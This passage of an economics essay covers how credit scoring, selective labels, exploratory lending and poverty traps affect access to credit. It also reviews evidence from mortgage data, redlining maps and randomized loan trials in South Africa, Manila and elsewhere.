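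In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found a milder version of this in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit files of 50 million people to property records, mortgage lenders and a marketing database from which they could infer race. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of a standard credit score was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

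Scores were less accurate for minority applicants partly because more of them had thin files, which record only a few loans or a few years of history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Past defaults also made scores less informative. Such differences in credit history explained roughly half of the accuracy gap between groups.

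Noise can lead to a refusal even when the applicant's score is good. A sensible lender treats a noisy score as partly luck and pulls its estimate towards the average for similar people:

estimate = (h × score + h₀ × average) / (h + h₀),

where h is the precision of the score and h₀ measures how tightly people cluster around the average. Suppose the average is 600, the applicant scores 700 and the lender requires an estimate of 660. If h is three times h₀, the estimate is 675 and the applicant gets the loan. If the two are equal, the estimate is 650 and the lender refuses. The applicant can't do much about this except build a longer record, which usually takes a loan.

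Noise could also explain Bakker and colleagues' finding that Black borrowers with a score of 650 fall behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, a similar pattern appears even when scores are noisy but unbiased, provided the groups' underlying risks differ. In a group with lower average creditworthiness, a larger share of the people who score 650 do so because random error raised their scores.

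To estimate the effect of noisy scores, Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lenders who combine the credit score with everything else they know. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had 2.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, from about 35%, and close about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people whom a fully informed lender would approve. For low-income applicants, the gap would shrink by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores would also reveal loans that lenders shouldn't have made. The model holds interest rates and people's underlying risk fixed. It counts a refusal as a mistake only if the loan would have been profitable, so it leaves out people whom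 an unprofitable loan would have helped.

### A better algorithm or better data?

Blattner and Nelson doubt that better software can close the accuracy gap between groups. They trained three kinds of model on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. The gap barely changed when they gave each group its own model or weighted the groups equally in training. They conclude that the files lack the information needed to close it.

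Albanesi and Vamossy conclude the opposite, since their model was almost as accurate for thin files as for thick ones. One likely reason is that Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the commercial score, so they could not improve accuracy much for either group, while Albanesi and Vamossy's model was much better than the score it replaced. Albanesi and Vamossy also studied the whole population, not just mortgage applicants, and their measure of default includes people who were already 90 days behind when the two-year period began, some of whom are easy to predict. Existing scores seem to waste some of the information in thin files, but those files may still contain too little for accurate prediction.

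Bank-account records could add some of what is missing, because they show income, savings and regular bills even for people who have never borrowed. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested this for FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, with support from the banks JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They joined bank-account data to credit files and predicted repayment over 12 months on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

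| Model | AUC | Approved at a strict 3% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, with bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, with bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Changing the algorithm helped far more than adding bank data. But the sample was a poor test of how much bank data helps applicants with thin files, because it contained few people without an ordinary credit history and too many with good scores and high incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more thin-file applicants, but they say they can't be sure.

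At the strict limit, machine learning led to more approvals and also cut the share of defaulters who got a loan by at least 9%. At the looser limits that subprime lenders use, approvals rose by less or fell, while the cut in loans to future defaulters was larger. A better score separates people who used to look alike, so we would expect it to help a strict lender find good payers among those it was refusing and a lax lender find bad risks among those it was accepting. Whether the people a lax lender now refuses are better off depends on the loan. Marginal payday borrowers like those Gathergood and colleagues studied were probably better off being refused.

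A lender's default rate is a poor guide to who gains from more accurate credit scores. *Screening with Price and Data*, which fits a model to an online lender that uses alternative data, finds that better data can raise default rates because the lender may start serving riskier pools of applicants. If its existing customers default 5% of the time and it adds new ones who default 10% of the time, its overall default rate rises. The new loans can still be profitable, and they may well help the borrowers.

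### When the price changes instead of the decision

Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. When they do, better data mostly shifts money from some borrowers to others, according to Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2025) in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*.

Suppose a lender charges everyone $100 for a loan because it can't tell safe borrowers, who cost it $90 each, from risky ones, who cost it $110. At that price, 100 people of each kind borrow, and the lender breaks even. Each $1 increase in the price a group faces means one fewer borrower from that group, and each $1 decrease means one more. Then the lender learns to tell the two groups apart and charges each borrower what they cost it.

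| | Prices move by $10 | Prices move by $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to safe borrowers | $1,050 | $512.50 |
| Loss to risky borrowers | $950 | $487.50 |
| Total gain | $100 | $25 |

In the $5 column, the two kinds of borrower cost $95 and $105. Halving the price change roughly halves what each side gains or loses but cuts the total gain to a quarter. Jansen and colleagues show that, for small price changes in general, borrowers' gains and losses grow in proportion to the change, while the total gain grows with its square because it comes only from the few people who start or stop borrowing.

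One study applied its method to the rule that removes bankruptcies from US credit reports after some years. It found that if lenders could see old bankruptcies forever, people who had once gone bankrupt would lose a lot, and the market as a whole would gain only a little.

If risky borrowers are also poorer, giving their welfare slightly more weight is enough to turn the overall gain from better data into a loss. In the $10 case, total welfare falls once a dollar is worth about 11% more to a risky borrower than to a safe one. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that a more accurate score is always an improvement, and unlike the problem of thin files, it doesn't go away as the data get better.

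### What a lender never learns from its refusals

All these comparisons face the selective labels problem, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants, and 95 repay. It refuses ten others who recently arrived in the country and have no credit file. Its model gives each of them a 0.7 chance of repaying, because its data includes very few people like them. Their actual chance could be higher or lower.

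| | Nine of the ten would repay | Six of the ten would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the lender can measure, on the 100 it approved | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on all 110 applicants | 87% | 90% |
| Lender's profit if it had approved the ten | +5 | −10 |

If nine of the ten refused newcomers would have repaid, the lender has made nine mistakes and given up a profit of 5. If only six would have repaid, refusing all ten was the right business decision. The lender's records are the same in both cases. When it retrains the model, it adds data only from the 100 loans it made, so next year's newcomers also score 0.7 and are refused. Its measured accuracy stays at 95% as long as this continues.

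A lender that overestimates how likely a group is to repay tends to correct the mistake, because it lends to them, they default, and its next model predicts more risk. If it underestimates the group, it refuses them and gets no repayment data that would reveal the error. Selective labels therefore tend to preserve undue pessimism, especially about groups that lenders have rarely served. The refused applicants also miss the chance to build a record that other lenders could use. Blattner and Nelson use the term credit score hysteresis for the way unequal access to credit leads to unequal data later.

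Researchers can partly get around the problem. Blattner and Nelson looked at how refused mortgage applicants handled their other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. This works well for mortgages because more than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file, but it doesn't work for the ten newcomers, who have no other debts.

They also used the fact that US banks lend more freely in poorer areas shortly before regulators examine their record of serving those areas. If a bank makes ten extra loans at such a time and sees three extra defaults, the marginal borrowers have a default rate of 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so banks didn't seem to be holding minority applicants to a stricter standard. But the estimates don't cover people well below the cut-off, whom banks refuse even when an examination is coming.

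### Lending in order to find out

The direct solution is to approve some of the people the model would refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues argued in 2020 that a lender which always applies a strict cut-off to its predictions can get stuck with a bad rule, and should instead give applicants below the cut-off some chance of approval. The lender can then see whether those it approves repay, which it would never have learned by refusing them.

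Suppose 1,000 newcomers apply every year. The lender thinks there is a one-third chance that newcomers repay 90% of the time and a two-thirds chance that they repay 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. It lends to 100 of them at random, with an expected loss of 0.5 per loan, or 50 in total. With 100 loans it can easily tell a 90% repayment rate from a 60% one, whereas ten loans would leave some doubt. If the newcomers turn out to be good payers, lending to all 1,000 brings in 500 a year from then on. There is a one-third chance of that, so the expected gain is about 167 a year, against a one-time expected loss of 50.

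The lender's owners pay for losses on the test loans at first, though they may recover the money from other customers. A government could instead cover the expected loss with a subsidy of 0.5 per test loan. Borrowers who default also bear some of the cost, and there would be about 40 of them if the pessimistic guess is right.

On these numbers any lender ought to run the test, but it may not keep the benefit. Once the newcomers repay, their credit files show it, and a rival can offer them a cheaper loan without paying for any of the defaults. If the first lender keeps only a fifth of the later profit, it expects about 33 a year and needs a year and a half to recover its 50. If competition eliminates the profit, it never recovers the 50, and each lender is better off waiting for another to run the test first.

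Lenders seem to worry about giving information away. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that US credit card companies withheld data on their customers' behaviour, which made it harder for rivals to target the biggest spenders. They also found that forcing companies to share the data would increase competition. That should mean better offers for people with a good track record, but it would also reduce the reward for lending to people without one. Their study covers existing cardholders, not test loans, so how much free-riding discourages exploratory lending is still a guess.

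The objection to this kind of exploration is that the lender is experimenting on people who came to it for money. They may not know that the lender expects to lose on their loan, and a default can stay on their record for years. Most of the benefit from what the lender learns goes to later applicants rather than to the borrowers who take the risk. And because exploration is most useful where data are scarcest, the defaults would be concentrated in already disadvantaged groups.

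This is more serious the further below the cut-off the lender goes. A test loan to someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying still raises the borrower's score on average, but at 0.6 it lowers the score by an average of 15 points, and the lender would be harming its test borrowers for other people's benefit. The practice is easier to defend than refusing sound applicants at random, because nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have had.

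A lender could reduce the harm by keeping the test loans small or by leaving defaults off the borrower's record. But people may repay a small loan with no penalties quite differently from an ordinary one, so the safer the experiment is for borrowers, the less the lender learns from it. Telling applicants about the test and letting them decline loses less information, although the people who accept may not be typical. If the lender tracks incomes as well as repayments, it can also compare the randomly approved and refused groups to learn whether the loans helped borrowers.

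## How does access to credit shape wealth over lifetimes and generations?

A refused loan can do lasting damage when the applicant has no other way to pay for an investment. Economists call this a credit constraint if the investment would have been worth more than it cost. In 1993, Galor and Zeira explained how credit constraints could keep families poor for generations. In their theory, two families with the same abilities can end up permanently unequal because one started with slightly less money.

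### Three families and a critical inheritance

Each person in the theory inherits some money, decides whether to pay for an education, works, and leaves a fixed share of their final wealth to one child. Education has a fixed cost, so a person can't pay half of it for half the benefit. Borrowers pay a higher interest rate than savers earn because lenders must spend money to stop borrowers from disappearing without repaying.

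Suppose education costs $100,000. Over a generation, savings grow to 1.5 times their value and debts to 3 times, which over 30 years means annual rates of about 1.4% and 3.7%. After basic living costs, an educated worker has $270,000 left from a lifetime's wages, and an uneducated worker has $45,000. Everyone leaves 40% of their final wealth to their child. If a person inherits x thousand dollars, their child inherits

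- 0.4 × (45 + 1.5x) = 0.6x + 18 if the parent doesn't study,
- 0.4 × (270 − 3 × (100 − x)) = 1.2x − 12 if the parent borrows part of the cost of studying,
- 0.4 × (270 + 1.5 × (x − 100)) = 0.6x + 48 if the parent can pay in full.

Borrowing to study makes a person better off if they inherit at least $50,000. But to leave their child as much as they received, they need to inherit at least $60,000. Families that start below $60,000 end up poor, and those that start above it end up rich.

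| Inheritance ($ thousands) | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Generation 2 | 42 | 54 | 72 |
| Generation 3 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 74.4 |
| Generation 4 | 43.9 | 51.4 | 77.3 |
| Generation 5 | 44.4 | 49.6 | 80.7 |
| Generation 6 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 84.9 |
| In the long run | 45 | 45 | 120 |

Nobody in Family A studies. The first four generations of Family B study, and each is better off for it, but because of their debts, each leaves a little less to the next. The fifth generation inherits too little for studying to pay off. Family C borrows less, so its inheritances grow until its members no longer need to borrow.

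Everyone who borrows in this example repays, so a lender using credit scores would have no reason to prefer one family to another. But if Family A's first generation could get one loan at the savers' rate, it would leave $72,000 instead of $42,000, and its descendants could then keep growing wealthier with ordinary loans.

Someone would still have to pay the lender's monitoring costs, which come to $60,000 in today's money. The borrower gains only $50,000, so an evaluation that stopped after one generation would find that the programme costs more than it gains. The family's gains exceed the cost by the third generation, counting only what each generation consumes and discounting at the savers' rate. A gift of $25,000 would also lift the family past the critical inheritance for less than half the cost, though its descendants' wealth would grow more slowly.

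The trap depends heavily on the cost of borrowing. If debts grew to 2.4 times their value over a generation instead of 3, every family would eventually reach $120,000.

### Can people save their way out?

The main counter-argument is that productive people can stop depending on lenders by starting small, saving their profits and expanding. Moll showed in 2014 that how well this works depends on how long a person's productivity lasts.

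Suppose an owner earns 20% a year on capital and can borrow as much as she owns at 5%. For every $100 of her own, she earns $40 on $200 of capital and pays $5 in interest. If she saves half of the remaining $35, her wealth grows by 17.5% a year. Her business would ideally have $100,000 of capital, so she needs $50,000 of her own. If she starts with $10,000, she reaches that amount in ten years.

If she stays productive for 30 years, the credit constraint slows her down for the first ten and then stops mattering. If her advantage lasts only five years, perhaps because competitors copy her idea, she never uses more than about $45,000 of capital. Moll found the same pattern for whole economies. Credit constraints cause small long-run losses when productivity is persistent, but the economy can take a long time to reach that long-run state. If productivity is short-lived, the economy gets to its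 long-run state quickly, but the losses are permanent.

A government that redirects credit, as India does by requiring banks to lend to priority sectors, therefore has the most to gain in the long run where productivity is short-lived. Choosing borrowers well is also hardest there, because last year's results are a poor predictor of next year's.

Self-financing also helps the families in Galor and Zeira's model less than it helps shop owners. An owner can expand a shop gradually out of savings, but half a degree may be worth little, and someone who spends 15 years saving for a degree has fewer working years left to use it.

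### When many people get credit at once

A large lending programme can change wages and interest rates, although a loan to one person doesn't. Suppose loans allow five of a village's labourers to open businesses that hire two workers each. The village now has five fewer people looking for work and ten more jobs. Wages rise, which helps workers who never borrowed and reduces the profits of existing employers. If the borrowing also pushes up interest rates, savers gain and other borrowers lose.

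Buera, Kaboski and Shin modelled a whole economy to study microfinance, or small loans to poor people. When they let wages and interest rates adjust, a large programme raised productivity but hardly changed average income. It shifted income from people who save a lot to people who save less, so the economy accumulated less capital. Most people still gained, mainly because wages rose.

These effects could mislead a lender or government that expands a successful pilot. Borrowers in a small pilot hire workers at the old wage, but borrowers in a national programme have to pay the higher wage that results from it, so each may gain less. Comparing borrowers with their neighbours also leaves out the wage increase that both receive.

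### Do poverty thresholds exist?

The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from Balboni and colleagues' 2022 study of about 6,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh. The development organisation BRAC had given productive assets, mostly cows, to households in randomly chosen villages, and the researchers followed them for 11 years. Households whose productive assets were worth more than roughly $500 after the transfer, adjusted for local prices, kept accumulating assets and moved from casual labour into running small livestock businesses. Households below that level slid back towards where they had started.

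The transfer was random, but the households' earlier wealth was not, so those who ended up above the threshold may have differed in other ways too. The transfer was also a gift. A family that bought the same cow with a loan would have to repay the loan from its income, so it would probably need more assets of its own to keep building wealth.

Other evidence counts against a general threshold. If small businesses faced a trap like Family A's, the first few hundred dollars of capital should earn very little. But in a 2006 study of very small Mexican firms, McKenzie and Woodruff found that those with the least capital had the highest returns, around 15% a month, so their owners could start small and grow. In a wider review in 2014, Kraay and McKenzie found little evidence that most proposed kinds of poverty trap were common.

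These findings can all be true, because whether a threshold exists depends on what a person needs to buy. A street trader can add stock a few dollars at a time, but a labourer who wants to keep cattle needs enough money for a whole cow. Easier credit would then have a permanent effect in some occupations and only speed up growth in others.

Credit constraints may also affect mobility between generations in rich countries, even without a sharp threshold. *Big Banks, Household Credit Access, and Intergenerational Economic Mobility* uses US credit records and data on children's incomes to test whether large local banks reduce mobility by making it harder for low-income households to borrow. It finds evidence that they do, although places with large banks may differ in other ways that affect children.

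### Reputation over a lifetime

Galor and Zeira's theory leaves out lenders' records of people's past behavior. *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle* (Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, 2025) examines how those records affect inequality as people age. In US data, people's credit score rankings spread out with age, especially between 20 and 40. Their incomes and consumption also become more unequal. The link between scores and income is weakest in people's early twenties, when lenders have seen few of their decisions.

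The model has patient and impatient people, and lenders can't tell directly which is which. Patient people tend to borrow less and default less, so lenders learn something from each choice. Suppose two thirds of people are patient, and that 30% of patient people and 60% of impatient people borrow. The chance that a borrower is patient is then

(2/3 × 0.3) / (2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The chance is 0.78 for somebody who doesn't borrow. Choices in the model are also partly random, so lenders never become certain about anyone, and a reputation takes time to form.

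A good reputation brings cheaper credit later, which gives people a reason to save, repay and work harder now. Patient people respond more strongly because they care more about the future. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a two-period version of their model in which people can make an effort to raise their future income.

| | Lenders keep records | Lenders keep no records |
|---|---|---|
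| People who make the effort | 55% | 37% |
| Lead of patient people in making the effort | 52 points | 34 points |
| People in debt | 66% | 81% |
| Default rate among borrowers | 34% | 51% |
| Average later income | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lead of patient people in later income | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Record-keeping raises average income and widens the gap between the two types. The researchers chose these parameters to show the mechanism, so the figures are not estimates for the United States.

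A fuller version of the model follows people from age 20 to 80 and matches some US patterns, including the correlation between income and credit ranking. Chatterjee and colleagues compared this economy, where patience is hidden from lenders, with one where lenders know who is patient. The average newcomer would prefer the second economy, but a one-time payment of only 0.05% of average income would make up the difference. Even impatient people slightly prefer the second economy, because although they lose the benefit of passing as patient, they no longer have to save and work as hard to look patient.

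But more information is not always better. In a 2023 model, the same researchers found that newcomers were better off on average if lenders kept no records at all. Loans cost more, but people who happened to be impatient could borrow on the same terms as everyone else, and the benefit of that insurance outweighed the loss of efficiency.

### What the model leaves out

Herkenhoff (2025), in *Discussion*, points out that effort in the model is unpleasant but costs no money. Someone who can't borrow can still make the effort, so the model leaves out the mechanism that traps Family A. If raising income required paying for tuition or childcare, a young person with no credit history might be unable to afford it just when the investment would be most useful. The model may therefore understate how much early access to credit affects later income.

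He also questions the assumption that lenders continually observe income. In his own work with US data, a 30% fall in earnings after a job loss lowered credit scores by only 0.05 standard deviations and hardly changed credit limits. About a third of those who lost their jobs borrowed more, which suggests that slow-moving scores provide some insurance.

The income data are another problem. Chatterjee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between income and credit score, but the credit bureau Equifax had estimated the incomes partly from credit records, so some of the correlation may come from the estimation method. Beer and colleagues found a correlation less than half as high between credit score and household income.

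In *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle*, a comment on the model, Albanesi (2025) argues that real credit scores are less accurate than the model assumes. Scores rise by more than 40 points on average between ages 26 and 41, partly because scoring formulas reward long credit histories. Her work with Vamossy suggests that the formulas reward them too much. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a scoring error that holds young people back, rather than lenders learning who is patient.

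The two sides also disagree about medical debt. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, hiding it from lenders raised the share of people with medical bills who failed to pay on time from 1% to 35%, because paying late no longer damaged their reputations. Albanesi replies that real medical debts are often wrong, change as insurers process claims, and do little to predict other defaults. Someone who waits for a bill to be corrected isn't showing impatience, so removing medical debts from credit files should have much less effect than in the model.

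Abolishing records would probably also have less effect than the model implies, because lenders would look for substitutes. Herkenhoff suggests treating the estimated effect as an upper limit. According to NBER's summary of the conference discussion, *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle*, Chatterjee agreed that without central records, banks can rely on what they learn from their own customers.

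### When employers check credit

In the United States, a poor credit record can also make it harder to find a job. In a 2009 survey, 60% of human resources staff said their companies checked applicants' credit. Corbae and Glover (2024), in *Employer Credit Checks*, model how these checks could trap a worker with bad credit. She takes longer to find a job, and without a job she can't borrow and repay to improve her record.

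Employers in the model check credit because productive workers default less often. For the median employed worker, a default cuts the estimated chance of being productive from 86% to 9%, and repayments raise it again only slowly. This does the most harm to productive workers who default because of a large unexpected expense.

The trap is mild for most productive workers. Compared with a world where employers could observe productivity, it adds one day to the median productive worker's job search, just under 13 days for those at the bottom tenth of credit scores, and nearly a month for those at the bottom hundredth. Across all workers, a default costs about 0.85% of wages over ten years.

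By 2018, eleven US states had restricted these checks. In the model, a ban shortens the average job search by 13 days for less productive workers and lengthens it by 2 days for productive workers. It also slightly weakens the incentive to repay debts. Only about 40% of people gain, but young people entering the economy gain the equivalent of 1.6% of consumption on average, because they start without a job or much of a credit record.

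Studies of bans on employer credit checks have found both benefits and harm. Friedberg and colleagues estimated that people in financial distress found jobs about 30% faster under the bans, a result that Corbae and Glover used to set up their model. But Bartik and Nelson found that bans made it significantly harder for Black job seekers to find work. A likely reason is that employers who can't see an applicant's credit record rely more on beliefs about the applicant's group, as in Coate and Loury's theory. Employers also advertised about 5.5% fewer jobs in the occupations the bans covered.

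Corbae and Glover's own analysis of credit files supports the effect on repayment. After a ban, people with scores one standard deviation above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt.

The effect of a bad credit record on earnings seems small once someone has a job. Dobbie and colleagues compared people whose bankruptcy disappeared from their credit reports after seven years with others who had to wait ten. Removing the bankruptcy from the report clearly increased borrowing, but the estimated effect on earnings was zero, with a margin of error of about 2% either way. People with bad credit earn much less on average than people with good credit, but most of that gap probably comes from other differences between the two groups.

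### Repayment habits that begin in childhood

Some of those differences may begin before a person first applies for a loan. Bakker and colleagues found that 62% of Americans from the poorest fifth of families had recently been at least 90 days late on a debt or bill by age 30, compared with 20% from the richest fifth. The figures were 73% for Black Americans and 36% for white Americans.

Income explains surprisingly little of the gaps in serious delinquency between groups. Each additional income percentile is associated with a 0.35-point lower chance of serious delinquency. Black and white people in their twenties are about 16 income percentiles apart, which accounts for less than 6 points of the 37-point gap between them. Adding wealth and more detailed income data explains no more than about a third of the gaps between groups. A parent's credit score also explains roughly a third of the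 gaps, even among people with similar incomes and wealth.

To find out whether childhood surroundings affect later repayment, the researchers studied families who moved. Among children who move to the same county, those who arrive younger spend more of their childhood there. If families who move early are otherwise similar to those who move late, a difference in the children's later repayment should reflect the extra years.

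Each extra year a child spent in a place with a debt delinquency rate 1 point lower reduced their later chance of delinquency by 0.02 points. Moving ten years earlier to a county with a rate 10 points lower would therefore reduce that chance by about 2 points. The result held when the researchers compared siblings, which rules out many differences between families. They conclude that childhood exposure explains at least half of the differences in delinquency between hometowns.

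Higher adult income accounted for at most a tenth of this effect. Financial knowledge, such as understanding compound interest, did not explain the gaps either. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that children may pick up local habits. For example, children who moved to an area where people often fell behind on car loans became more likely to have trouble with car loans in particular.

For a lender, these findings complicate the case for easier credit. A loan may break the cycle of refusal and default for someone who defaults because earlier lenders refused them, but it may only add another missed payment to the record of someone who defaults because of habits or support networks formed in childhood. Still, parents' access to credit helps determine where a child grows up, so lending rules could affect repayment a generation later.

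### The 1930s neighbourhood maps

The longest-running evidence on how access to credit shapes wealth comes from maps drawn in the late 1930s by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression. Its staff graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red. The term redlining, which means refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, comes from this practice.

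Red neighbourhoods are still poorer today, but they were already poorer when the HOLC graded them. In a 2021 study, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder tried to separate the effect of the grades from these earlier differences. They compared areas on either side of the map boundaries with areas on either side of similar lines that the HOLC had not drawn. They also looked at boundaries whose placement had little to do with existing differences between neighbourhoods. In both cases, a lower grade led to less home ownership, lower house values and more racial segregation in later decades.

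Their third test used the fact that the HOLC generally mapped only cities with more than 40,000 people. Cities just above that size later had worse outcomes than those just below it, which again suggests the maps did harm. In related work with other colleagues, the researchers found that children born on the lower-graded side of a boundary around 1980, some 40 years after the HOLC drew it, did worse as adults.

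Fishback and colleagues dispute the role of the maps. They found that the HOLC lent widely in neighbourhoods it coloured red, including to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages, did exclude poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city residents lived. But it had done so from the start, using its own data, and the pattern of mortgages it insured hardly changed after the HOLC drew its maps. In separate work, Fishback and other colleagues concluded that most Black households were in red areas because earlier discrimination had pushed them into poor neighbourhoods, and that racial bias in drawing the maps explained little of this.

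If the FHA avoided much the same areas that the HOLC coloured red, the boundary comparisons could be measuring the effects of the FHA's decisions rather than those of the maps. The FHA's decisions are less likely to explain the comparison of city sizes, because it insured mortgages in both larger and smaller cities, but that comparison relies on far fewer places. The case that decades of withheld credit caused the later gaps is therefore stronger than the case that the maps themselves did. Fishback and colleagues' evidence that the FHA excluded these neighbourhoods before the maps existed makes withheld credit a more plausible cause.

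## What happened when marginal applicants were given loans at random?

People who get loans usually differ from people who don't, so we can learn little about the effects of loans by comparing the two groups. Several lenders have removed this problem by approving some marginal applicants at random. In one trial, the applicants chosen for approval were more likely to stay in work and less likely to go hungry. In another, the chosen applicants' businesses shrank and their incomes hardly changed.

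### A second look at refused applicants in South Africa

In 2004, a South African company was making four-month loans to low-paid workers at about 200% annual interest. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470 in four instalments. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008; journal version 2010) describes how the company tested its decisions to refuse applicants. Of roughly 3,000 new applicants at eight branches, loan officers approved 1,405 as usual and rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable. The other 787 were marginal applicants whom they would normally have refused too.

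A computer picked 325 of the 787 applicants at random for the officers to approve. The officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, and they lent to only 53% of the 325. The effect on a person who got a loan is therefore about twice the difference between the 325 and the other 462. Surveyors who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 households six to twelve months after they applied.

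| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of being picked for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant in work | 80% | +10.8 points |
| Household went hungry in the past month | 14% | −5.8 points |
| Household above the poverty line | 61% | +7.4 points |
| Household's rank by earnings | 45th percentile | +5.0 percentiles |

The effects on work and hunger are statistically significant, while the other two are borderline. The rise in earnings was about 16% of median income. The approved group also took out 28% more loans in total, so those who were refused had not simply borrowed the money elsewhere.

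Everyone had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs. Only 3% of the loans that households reported were for a business, while 19% were for transport, including car repairs. If a worker can't get to work, a small loan may prevent a much larger loss, even if the loan is very expensive.

The effect on jobs looks too large, though. About 24% of the refused group were out of work by the time of the survey. Doubling the 10.8 points gives 21.6, so the loans would have to have prevented nearly all the job losses borrowers would otherwise have had. When surveyors asked directly about leaving a job, the two groups differed by only 2.8 points.

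However, the approved group scored 0.15 standard deviations worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, mainly because of stress. The research network J-PAL notes that men's symptoms of depression fell even though their stress rose. On an index of all the outcomes, the approved group did 0.07 standard deviations better.

To check for delayed harm, Karlan and Zinman obtained credit scores for up to 27 months after the applications. After two years, people in the approved group were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a score. Among those with a score, the two groups' averages differed by less than 2 points on a base of about 635, so there was no sign that the loans caused a wave of later defaults. But the scores were a poor guide to how people were doing, since their correlation with the index of survey outcomes was slightly negative, at −0.10. A researcher who looked only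 at scores would have missed this and concluded that the loans hardly mattered.

### Was the cut-off too strict?

The company had been in business for over 20 years and was one of the most profitable lenders of its kind in the country. But its senior managers suspected that branch staff were refusing too many people, and the experiment supported this suspicion.

| | Loans approved as usual | Marginal loans |
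|---|---|---|
| Repaid in full | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Profit per loan, after staff costs | 284 rand | 201 rand |

At the most profitable cut-off, marginal loans would only break even. The randomly approved loans earned about $32 each, so the company could probably have increased its profit by approving even more applicants.

Partial repayment may explain why a cut-off that was too strict could have looked right. If defaulters repay nothing, a loan of 1,000 rand either earns 470 or loses 1,000, and the break-even repayment rate is 0.68, barely below the rate at which the marginal borrowers repaid. But the company's totals imply that borrowers who failed to repay in full still repaid about three quarters of what they had borrowed. When that and staff costs are included, the break-even rate falls to roughly 0.45. An officer who assumed every default was a total loss would have been much too cautious.

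The result applies only to those of the 787 marginal applicants whom officers were willing to approve on a second look. The profit estimate also depends on assumptions about staff time. The company lost its independence in a merger before it could apply the results.

### The same idea in Manila

Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, ran a similar experiment with First Macro Bank, which lends to owners of very small businesses around Manila. The bank charged about 60% a year on 13-week loans, typically of $220. It scored applicants from 0 to 100 and treated those between 31 and 59 as marginal. A computer approved these 1,601 people with a probability of 60% or 85%, depending on their score. Surveyors reached 70% of them, nearly all between 11 and 22 months later.

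On average, households in the approved group ended up with 0.10 fewer businesses, compared with an average of 1.28, and 0.26 fewer helpers. Their monthly profits were about 15% higher, but the margin of error easily includes zero. The researchers found no clear change in household income or food quality, and self-reported well-being was slightly lower. These results don't fit the standard case for microcredit, which is that owners lack capital, so a loan lets them expand, earn more and live better.

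Men's profits rose by about 7,400 pesos a month from an average of about 18,000, excluding the most extreme answers. Women's rose by 2,600, which could be due to chance. Applicants with above-average incomes also seemed to gain more than poorer ones. These results raise doubts about microlenders' usual focus on poor women, but the sample included only 165 men and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

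Karlan and Zinman suggest that a loan could shrink a business because owners had been employing relatives and neighbours partly as a favour, in the hope of help in an emergency. With a bank to turn to, they could let unproductive workers go. People in the approved group also bought less insurance and were more confident of getting a substantial sum from friends or family if they needed it. Some owners may also have cut back because they had repayments to meet. With dozens of outcomes and several subgroups, a few striking results would turn up by chance.

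### Seven trials taken together

Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, combined the Manila data with trials from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. The method assumes that the true effects in the seven places are related but not identical, and estimates both their average and how much they vary. It pulls a noisy result from one country towards the results from the others.

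The average effect on household businesses and consumption was small and possibly negligible. About 60% of the variation between the trials' results was sampling noise, so the effects differed less across the seven places than they had appeared to in the separate papers. In an earlier version of the analysis, Meager thought the effect was probably positive but could not rule out a negative one.

Some of these averages look small because few people borrowed. In the trial in Hyderabad, India, a lender opened branches in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, and the researchers surveyed households there whether or not they took a loan. The share with a microcredit loan was only 8.4 percentage points higher there than in the other neighbourhoods. If a loan affects only the person who takes it, an average gain of $1 per household would mean about $12 for each extra borrower. In Manila, 72% of the people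 picked for approval got a loan, so low borrowing can't explain the weak results there.

The Bosnian trial is the closest to the South African one, because the lender made loans to people it would normally have refused. Augsburg and colleagues reported in 2015 that, 14 months later, more of these people were self-employed and their profits may have risen. But they were also consuming and saving less, and teenagers aged 16 to 19 were working more in the family business. These sacrifices may have been sensible if the family later earns more, though some of the harm would appear only years later if the teenagers gave up schooling.

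### Hyderabad after six years

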